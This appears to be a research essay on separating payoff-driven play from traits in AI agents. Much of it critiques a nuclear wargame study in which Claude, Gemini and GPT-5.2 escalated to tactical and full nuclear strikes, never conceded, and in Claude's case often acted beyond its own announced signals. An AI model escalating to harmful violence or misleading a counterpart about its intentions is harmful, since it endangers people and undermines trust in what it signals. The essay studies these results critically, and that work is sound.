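| **A withdraws moderately (−53)** | −53 | −133 | −503 |
| **A returns to start (0)** | 0 | −80 | −450 |
| **A assaults (80)** | 80 | 0 | −370 |
| **A uses a tactical weapon (450)** | 450 | 370 | 0 |

Of these four responses, the tactical strike gives the best territorial result for that turn, whatever B does. The rules also give nuclear weapons an extra advantage against conventional forces.

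Matching an attack does not deter it in this game. Suppose both sides are at 80 and B always copies A's last action. If A moves to 450, it gains territory from a gap of 370. B then moves to 450 as well, which closes the gap, but A keeps what it gained. To recover the territory, B has to go higher than A. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, retaliation works because mutual attack is worse for both agents than mutual peace. Here one side's territorial gain is the other's loss, so mutual escalation has the same effect on the balance as mutual restraint.

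Nuclear strikes do reduce both sides' conventional forces. Each side loses about 23% per turn if both are at 450, and 70% if both are at 1000. But victory depends on territory, not surviving forces, and civilian deaths carry no penalty. The main reason to hold back is that the game ends in mutual destruction if both sides choose 1000, the top of the ladder. An agent that considers this worse than defeat faces something like Chicken at that point.

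One rule favours using nuclear weapons over threatening to use them. Until one side makes a nuclear strike, the threats at 850 and 950 count as only 350 when the software calculates territory, while a tactical strike counts as 450. Payne included the rule to preserve the distinction between threatening and acting.

The game gives a side little reason to make a concession. A moderate withdrawal gains less territory than returning to the start in every column of the table. It might slightly reduce combat losses or make the opponent less wary, but a model could also try to reassure its opponent with a non-binding peaceful signal. A side with a safe lead on the last turn could make a small concession and still win, but it would gain nothing by conceding. The rules include no negotiated settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting on.

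The scenario prompts gave the models little reason to concede either. In one scenario, the models read that backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another that it would set off challenges around the world. A contest for minerals had a winner-takes-all rule. In the First Strike scenario, the models read that failing to act pre-emptively meant "certain destruction". This wasn't true of the simulation, since Claude opened one First Strike game at 0 and still beat Gemini.

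Payne finds it puzzling and somewhat alarming that the models never made concessions. He suggests that training may have made them unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. Either could be true, but an agent with neither problem would also avoid concessions under these rules.

The scoring may also account for some of the study's lessons about strategy. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games despite having nuclear superiority, which he presents as a challenge to theories that stress material power. But the rule for territory compares the two sides' actions, not the size of their arsenals. He also found that opponents de-escalated after only 4 of the 28 nuclear strikes. De-escalating would have widened the gap between the two sides' actions in the attacker's favour.

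This explanation assumes that the models were trying to win. Payne says the code doesn't make their objective explicit, and he assumes it is the security of the state. The models could see the balance of territory, and some of their written reasoning mentions being close to total victory, but a model could also care about avoiding nuclear war. Restraint might then be its best response even if it lowered the chance of winning. The rules explain why a player that wants to win would escalate, but not how much each model wanted to win.

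### Restraint and deadlines

The three models responded to these rules differently. In nine games, the only time limit was the 40-turn maximum. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The win–loss records leave out games between copies of the same model:

| | Record without deadline | Record with deadline | Average action without deadline | Average action with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
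| **Claude** | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| **Gemini** | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |

The contrast is sharper in the highest action each model reached in a game. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, while Claude's was around 850 in both.

Claude's consistency need not reflect a trait, because the rules rewarded escalation with or without a deadline, and a player that only wanted to win would also have been consistent. GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games is harder to explain by the rules. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, and holding back while it was behind never improved its position. It also could not count on a later chance to recover, because an opponent could win at any time by taking a 5-point lead. Eight of the nine open-ended games ended that way.

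Payne attributes this restraint to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give responses people rate highly. Raters may have preferred peaceful answers, and that preference may have carried over into the simulation. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

GPT-5.2 could have had a stable preference even though its behavior changed under a deadline. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 1 to winning and −0.3 to using a nuclear weapon. In an open-ended game, it estimates that a strike would raise its chance of winning from 40% to 60%. The gain of 0.2 is less than 0.3, so it holds back. On the last turn before a deadline, it estimates that a strike would raise its chance from 5% to 60%. The gain is now 0.55, so it strikes. A second model that assigns −0.1 to using the weapon would strike in both cases. The deadline changes the first model's behavior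 but not the second's because their preferences differ.

Payne reads the result in a similar way. He calls GPT-5.2 a conditional pacifist and says its training gave it a high threshold for escalation but not an absolute limit. As further evidence, he notes that even its most extreme plans were designed to avoid population centres. In one late game, GPT-5.2's stated reason for nuclear use was that the alternative was certain defeat. As in the simpler games, such an explanation is only weak evidence of why the model acted as it did.

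Payne never ran the same scenario with and without a deadline, so the deadline may not have caused the change. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in power. The games with deadlines included threats of annihilation and regime change, and one of those prompts included an explicit statement that success required nuclear action. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline from the scenario, but he thinks the models' consistency across scenarios suggests that the deadline caused the change.

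The minerals scenario offers some support for his view. It had a deadline but no threat to anyone's survival, and GPT-5.2's peaks there were between 450 and 725, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended games. The winner-takes-all rule could also have raised the peaks, though. Payne also writes that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the First Strike scenario when the deadline was not enforced. His argument depends on this comparison, but his list of open-ended games includes none from that scenario.

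The samples are also small. GPT-5.2's open-ended median comes from five games, one of them against itself. All six of its wins against other models came in games with deadlines. If those wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, the chance of this would have been about 3%. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't show what caused the pattern. Payne says that 21 games can't establish robust statistical confidence for all the findings, and the study had not been peer-reviewed when Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* covered it.

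Different pairs of models played the same alliance scenario. Claude and Gemini reached 850 and finished in 16 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575 in 19 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 never went above 125 and played all 40 turns. Payne concludes that the characteristics of the players mattered more than the structure of the situation. The scenario and rules didn't determine the outcome by themselves, but one game per pairing isn't enough to measure how large the differences between models are.

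### Accidents that became nuclear wars

At 125 and above, each action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which always made the action one to three rungs more severe. The side responsible learned that it was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games.

Some critics complain that this rule produced the nuclear wars that the study reported, and they are right about two of the three cases that reached 1000, the top of the ladder. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in another, and accidents raised both to full nuclear war. The jump from 725 was the largest possible. In the third case, Gemini chose 1000 deliberately, in the First Strike scenario.

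Payne discloses this several times and treats it as a sign that GPT-5.2 was trying to stop short of total war. But the paper is inconsistent, because Payne also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing to reach 1000", and a few of the paper's notes describe the model as having chosen that option. The accidents don't explain why GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, which were already far above anything it had done without a deadline.

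Luck also affects the comparison with Claude, which never reached 1000, the level for full nuclear war. Payne reports that Claude reached exactly 850, a nuclear threat, ten times and interprets this as a deliberate ceiling. An accident of two or three rungs would have taken it from 850 to 1000. If Claude chose 850 each time and accidents of one, two and three rungs were equally likely, the chance of at least one full nuclear war in ten such choices was between 29% and 65%. Claude therefore avoided full nuclear war partly by luck, although its choices still suggest that 850 was a deliberate limit.

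Accidents could have raised the count of tactical strikes too, since a threat (350) is only one rung below a tactical strike (450). The published rates for each model appear to include accidents, because every full nuclear war listed for GPT-5.2 (14% of its games) was accidental. Counting only the actions the models chose would better measure what they were willing to do.

No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents took accidents to be deliberate, which Payne compares to the human tendency to blame other people's behaviour on their character. But this was often a reasonable guess for an opponent that had seen Claude's record. When Claude acted at a level between 200 and 500, it went beyond its signal 70% of the time, and the chance of an accident was never more than 15%. The accidents could still have started fights that neither side wanted, much as a false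 alarm can start a price war between firms that are both keeping their agreement.

### Earlier wargames and new variations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already tested how likely language-model agents are to escalate in simulated international conflicts. The models included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude. They escalated readily and sometimes used nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The concern is older than language models. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites a 2021 study in which wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

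Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that the moral boundary at first nuclear use, which has held since 1945, "simply wasn't there" for the models in his tournament. The tournament had no human players, so he is comparing the models with real leaders, who had far more to lose than a game. People playing under the same scoring rules might also have used the weapons.

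*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes another wargame, in which the players' goals were varied. AI played both sides of a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and could make any move instead of picking from a menu. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again, this time without demonstrations, after the researchers gave Red tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, the researchers instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

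League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. They ran each version only a few times and say that their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Even if the result holds up, the objective would explain why Red pushed harder, but not why it accepted nuclear weapons as a means. Objectives also can't explain all of Payne's results, because models that played under the same rules behaved differently.

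League and Dawson also suggest that a model may be repeating history, which fits neither explanation. In their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. This seemed to reflect neither a best response nor a general tendency toward war. Models in a Cold War setting might similarly repeat what they have read about nuclear strategy. Payne answers a version of this objection by noting that his three models received the same historical cues but behaved very differently. Simple repetition is therefore an incomplete explanation, though each model could have learned to repeat different things.

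*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's simulations were in English and asks whether the cultural associations of other languages could strengthen restraint. Switching languages would leave the players' incentives unchanged. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying whether the players have a set goal and whether they choose from a menu. Neither design would show whether models concede when it is in their interest. Testing that would require rerunning Payne's simulation with a settlement that both sides value more than continued fighting.

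## Which observations separate equilibrium play from a trait?

Suppose two agents have attacked each other in each of a million rounds, and nobody knows their payoffs. If each is playing a best response to the other's attack, P must be at least as high as S, but R and T could be anything. The payoffs could even all be zero, since *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) points out that all-zero payoffs are compatible with any equilibrium. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

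Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, ask which payoffs could have motivated the behaviour seen at an equilibrium, and show how to find them efficiently when a few numbers describe the game. But payoffs that fit the behaviour may not be the ones that caused it.

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) describes two hunters who always hunt stag together, which is consistent with more than one set of payoffs. In one, each gets 2 if both hunt stag, 0 if only one does, and −1 if neither does, so hunting stag is best whatever the other does. In another, both still get 2 for hunting stag together, but if only one does, that hunter gets −1 and the one hunting hare gets 2. If both hunt hare, each gets −10. The second set of payoffs adds equilibria in which only one of them hunts stag.

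Even a researcher who knows the payoffs may be unable to predict how patient agents will behave, because the folk theorem implies that such agents may have a huge range of equilibria.

Barbara and colleagues estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit the observed play, instead of picking one table. Very rare actions make this difficult. Suppose two agents are at an exact equilibrium and one always attacks. If the other always attacks too, attacking must earn it at least as much as keeping the peace. If it keeps the peace once in a billion rounds, the two actions must earn it the same, because an agent at an equilibrium mixes only between equally good actions. These cases imply very different payoffs, but we can't tell them apart from any practical record. Allowing for slightly imperfect play makes the problem solvable. It is also more realistic for learning agents, which sometimes keep the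 peace only because they are exploring.

### What a second partner reveals

Changing the partner's behaviour can reveal payoffs that a single pairing hides. Suppose an agent usually takes the better action but sometimes errs, and errs less when more is at stake. If its partner attacks with probability p, let the agent's own attack rate a satisfy

ln[a/(1 − a)] = p × fear + (1 − p) × greed.

Against a partner that attacks half the time, an attack rate of 73% implies that greed and fear add up to 2. Three quite different games fit:

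| Game | Greed | Fear | Attack rate if partner attacks half the time | If partner never attacks | If partner always attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| **Stag hunt** | −1 | 3 | 73% | 27% | 95% |
| **Chicken** | 3 | −1 | 73% | 95% | 27% |

A million more rounds with the original partner would not separate these games, but a modest number with a partner that never attacks would.

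Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove a stronger result for games where one player commits to a policy and the other responds to it. In some of these games, no single policy for the first player reveals enough about the second player's rewards, even with unlimited data. Their algorithm therefore keeps choosing new policies that should produce informative responses. Each halving of the loss from acting on the estimated rewards takes about four times as many interactions. They tested the method in a simulation of rangers and poachers. The method assumes that researchers know how strongly the agent responds to payoffs. Otherwise, they couldn't distinguish an agent with large payoffs and a weak response from one with small payoffs and a strong response.

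Experimenters can also measure an agent's payoffs by paying it. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) considers an outsider who observes the agents' actions and can pay them based on how they play. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a payment of just over 1 point for each peaceful move should be enough to stop an agent attacking. An agent with the taste for attacking described earlier, worth 1.5 points, would need just over 2.5. If the experimenters wrote the scoring rule, they can measure a taste that the rule leaves out by comparing the two payments, provided the agent understands the offer.

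### Noisy equilibrium can fit any single game

Real agents make mistakes, so researchers often use a looser concept than Nash equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, a random disturbance makes each action look better or worse than it is. Each agent takes the action that looks best, and its expectations about the others' noisy play are correct. In the usual version, the probability of choosing action j is

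exp(λuⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λuₖ),

where uⱼ is the action's expected payoff and λ is the agent's sensitivity to payoffs. With λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma used earlier, attacking always earns 1 point more than not attacking. An attack rate of 60% implies a λ of about 0.41, and a rate of 95% implies about 2.94. Each rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100% has a λ that fits it, so a good fit in this game is almost no evidence of equilibrium play.

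*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that if researchers don't fix the form of the disturbances, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any single game, as long as the agents take every action at least occasionally.

Their method of proof works as follows for two actions. Suppose attacking earns 1 point less than keeping the peace, but an agent attacks 90% of the time. The disturbance to the payoff from peace is a number drawn evenly from the range −10 to 10. The disturbance to the payoff from attacking is that number plus 2, minus 20 if the result is above 10. Each disturbance is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and averages zero, so neither seems to favour an action. But in 90% of draws, the disturbance for attacking is 2 points higher, which outweighs the 1-point disadvantage, so the agent attacks. A range of −100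 to 100 would give an attack rate of 99%.

A researcher who doesn't know the payoffs therefore can't infer anything about them from behaviour in one game without further assumptions. Haile and colleagues recommend comparing several games and assuming that the disturbances follow the same distribution in each. With two actions, an agent must then attack at least as often when the advantage of attacking rises. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) responded to an earlier version of the criticism with a stricter definition that requires agents to choose better actions more often, which rules out the 90% attacker in the example. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) developed a test that doesn't require a particular formula for the noise.

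Noise around the best response may not stay constant when the stakes change. With a fixed λ, multiplying all payoffs by ten should make agents defect more often in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In the scaling experiments described earlier, GPT-4o instead defected more as the payoffs got smaller. Those games lasted ten rounds, so the comparison is rough, but constant noise doesn't explain the pattern well.

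### Assuming low regret instead of equilibrium

Agents that are still learning may not be near an equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, in *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015), therefore assume only that an agent does nearly as well as it would have done by repeating its best single action throughout. They applied this assumption to advertisers bidding for space beside Microsoft's search results, using data that showed the bids but not how much a click was worth to each advertiser.

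Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 20 more clicks for an extra $60, and a lower bid would have lost it 20 clicks and saved $30. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth between $1.50 and $3 to it. If its bidding could be up to $10 worse than the best fixed bid, the range widens to $1 to $3.50. The method produces a set of pairs, each with a possible value per click and the regret needed to explain the bids.

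Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers typically bid well below their estimated values, often by as much as 40%. Some listings in each account had almost no error, which is consistent with best responses. Most had larger errors, which suggests that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on them.

The same reasoning can partly separate a taste for attacking from a mistake. In the table where a lone attacker gets 2 and mutual peace gives 3, an agent that attacks a peaceful partner in every round loses 1 point each time. It may have a taste for attacking worth at least 1 point, or no such taste and a 1-point error. A taste worth 0.6 with an error of 0.4 would also fit. The record shows only that the taste and the error add up to at least 1.

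This method can mislead when agents respond to each other's past moves, because it holds the partner's recorded moves fixed. Suppose two agents use grim trigger and keep the peace throughout a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points per round, but always attacking would appear to earn 4. An analyst using the method would conclude that each agent made a 1-point error or disliked attacking, when the threat of retaliation was enough to keep the peace.

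Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, extend the approach to other games and recommend it mainly for decentralised markets, where they consider collusion less of a concern. They apply it to sellers of used smartphones and estimate average markups of $21 to $51 per phone. As with the advertisers, the method gives a range rather than a single estimate.

### Six interventions

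Researchers who can run experiments don't have to rely on a passive record. The table shows what each of four explanations predicts for agents that currently fight. "Payoff-driven play" means that attacking is the best response whatever the partner does. "Equilibrium selection" means that a peaceful equilibrium also exists.

| Intervention | Payoff-driven play | Equilibrium selection | Trait | Pair-specific convention |
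|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Change the payoffs and let the agents adjust** | Attacks stop once peace is the best response | Attacks continue until the hostile equilibrium disappears | Attacks continue even at some cost | The old pattern may break up |
| **Change the wording but not the payoffs** | No change | Attacks may stop if the words change what agents expect | Little change | The pattern survives if the agents still recognise the situation |
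| **Put another agent in the same seat** | The newcomer learns to attack | The newcomer attacks if it expects an attack | The attack rate depends on the newcomer | The pattern breaks up |
| **Give the agent a new partner** | Attacks continue | Attacks continue if it expects an attack | Attacks continue | The pattern breaks up |
| **Compute its best response** | Low regret | Low regret, as at the peaceful equilibrium | High regret where attacks don't pay | Regret may be high even with the original partner |
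| **Move it to a different game** | Behaviour follows the new payoffs | Behaviour follows expectations in the new game | The tendency carries over | The pattern doesn't carry over |

Several of these tests can give the same result under both explanations. An agent that attacks every new partner may have an aggressive trait or may be in a prisoner's dilemma, so the researcher also has to change the payoffs to tell which. Low regret is also consistent with a trait wherever attacking gives the higher payoff.

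The results also depend on whether the agents can keep learning. A frozen policy for the apple game can't detect that the scoring rule has changed, so the agent will keep shooting. This would show that shooting has become a habit, but not that the agent would resist new incentives. If the agent soon stops shooting once learning resumes, the habit is weak. Freezing is more useful in the new-partner test, as in the audit of pricing agents, because it prevents the agents from forming a new convention while the researcher is measuring the old one.

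Replacing one agent in a pair runs two of the tests at once, because the newcomer is in a new seat and the remaining agent has a new partner. The researcher should record each agent's behaviour separately. With more agents, she can run every pairing. Suppose agents attack in 50% of rounds on average, A attacks in 70%, and B's partners attack it 10 points more often than average. A should then attack B in about 80% of rounds. If A does so in only 20%, the 60-point gap comes from something specific to that pair.

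Comparisons between models need many repetitions. In the ten-model comparison discussed earlier, *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* estimated that the share of detectable differences between models levelled off at about 150 runs per pairing. The estimate is for scores, not attack rates, but it suggests caution about studies with 20 games per condition.

### An invented data set

Suppose a researcher tests models A and B in one-round games against anonymous partners, with 200 games for each combination of model and payoffs. One setting uses the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma. The other adds a fine of 2 points for each attack, so attacking earns 1 point less than keeping the peace whatever the partner does.

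| Attack rate | No fine | Fine of 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| **Model B** | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| **Average** | 85% | 35% | 60% |

The main effect of the game is the 50-point gap between the two settings. If nothing else in the prompt changed, the researcher can conclude that the fine reduces attacks. This doesn't establish that the models play an equilibrium, because agents with many different preferences might attack less when attacking costs more.

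The main effect of the model is the 20-point gap between A and B. The models must differ in some way, because they faced the same payoffs and similar partners. But A attacks more often when there is no fine, so it would be misleading to call B more aggressive in general.

The fine lowers A's attack rate by 80 points and B's by only 20. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 60 points, with a margin of error of about 11. B's 60% attack rate under the fine is the most informative number in the table because attacking is never a best response there, so neither the payoffs nor an expectation of attack can justify it. The games last one round and the partners are strangers, so B can't be following a pair-specific convention either.

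Regret leads to the same conclusion. An agent loses 1 point for each wrong choice, so under the fine, A's average regret is 0.1 and B's is 0.6. Without the fine, they are 0.1 and 0.2. A is close to a best response in both settings, and B is close only when attacking is the better choice.

The formula for noisy choice can describe both models. A's attack rates fit a sensitivity λ of about 2.2 and no taste for attacking, while B's fit a λ of about 0.49 and a taste worth about 1.8 points. But these fits have the problem that Haile and colleagues describe, because two parameters can fit two attack rates exactly. B's rates would fit just as exactly if B attacked out of habit in 40% of games, whatever the payoffs, and followed the payoffs with some noise in the rest.

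A third setting, with a fine of 10 points, can separate these explanations. A taste worth 1.8 points predicts that B will attack about 3% of the time, whereas the habit predicts about 40%. To find out what triggers a habit, the researcher could reword the prompt while keeping the fine. If B's attack rate then fell from 60% to 15%, the original wording would explain most of its attacks. If it stayed at 60%, she could move B to a game such as Chicken and pair it with a partner it knows will attack. B would also lose points by attacking there, so if it still attacked, the case for a trait would be stronger.

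The same attack rates could have a different explanation if only lone attackers paid the fine. Attacking would then be the best response for a model that expected its partner to attack more than half the time. A and B might have the same preference for attacking, but A might expect peace while B expects an attack. To check this, the researcher could tell both models that their partner is certain to keep the peace. If B's attack rate then fell to A's level, their expectations would explain the difference.

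### When equilibrium produces the trait

An agent may prefer attacking for its own sake because that preference earned points during training. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed the indirect evolutionary approach in the early 1990s to analyse such preferences. In this approach, agents act on their preferences, but the preferences spread according to the points they earn rather than how satisfied the agents are.

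Suppose a population plays Chicken with the earlier payoffs (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0). Some agents have a taste for attacking worth 5 points, so they always attack, and everyone can see which agents have it. An ordinary agent that meets one of them gives way, because giving way earns 1 and attacking earns 0. Not counting the pleasure of attacking, the attacker then gets 4 points, and two attackers who meet get 0 each. Two ordinary agents average 2 each at the mixed equilibrium.

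If a share x of the population has the taste, those agents average 4(1 − x) points and the others average x + 2(1 − x). These averages are equal when x is 2/3. A taste that starts in a few agents therefore spreads until two-thirds of the population has it. Everyone then averages 1.33 points, compared with 2 before the taste appeared.

These agents have a trait in the full sense, because after training they will attack even in games where attacking loses them points, and an experimenter would be right to attribute this to the agents. But the payoffs in training explain why so many have the trait. If the payoff for a collision had been −2 points during training (P = −2), only a third of the agents would have acquired it. Lowering that payoff after training would not change agents whose preferences are fixed.

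The taste spreads because others can see it and respond. If it were invisible, ordinary agents could respond only to the overall attack rate. As long as fewer than half of the agents had the taste, the ordinary agents would attack just often enough to keep that rate at 1/2. Everyone would average 2 points, so the taste would bring no advantage.

Training may also have produced GPT-5.2's restraint in the nuclear wargame, if human raters rewarded peaceful answers, as Payne suggests. The training payoffs would then help explain the trait, but the payoffs in the wargame, where restraint led to defeat, would not.

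A known trait can also determine which equilibrium other agents play. In the table where a lone attacker gets 2, ordinary agents could remain peaceful, but if A knows that B will attack whatever happens, A's best response is to attack too. Their records are then identical, even though B attacks because of a trait and A because of its situation. Replacing B with an ordinary agent that expects peace could end the fight once A knows about the change, but replacing A with another ordinary agent would not.

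### Choosing an explanation

The payoffs are a better explanation than a trait when agents with different histories all learn to attack, and all stop once peace becomes the best response. A researcher can predict this knowing nothing about the individual agents except that they pursue the stated payoffs and can learn.

Equilibrium selection is a better explanation than a trait when the same agents can sustain either peace or fighting under the same payoffs. A direct test is to force both agents to keep the peace for a while and then let them choose again. If peace lasts, the earlier fighting depended on expectations or learning history. A return to fighting is weaker evidence than lasting peace, because the forced period may have been too short for the agents to revise their estimates.

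A trait explains more when one agent keeps attacking across partners and games, even where it loses points by doing so and other agents in its place would stop. The claim is most useful when it includes a number, because "B will give up about 1.8 points to attack" predicts when B should stop, while "B is aggressive" fits almost anything B does. If the behaviour depends on one particular partner, a convention explains it better than a trait.

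In the invented data, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of B's aggression comes from the game, because the game's effect depends on the size of the fine and on which model is playing. If the fine were 0.1 points instead of 2, the game would seem to matter much less, even though neither model had changed. When nobody can intervene, as with the two agents that fought for a million rounds, a researcher can at most report every explanation that still fits.
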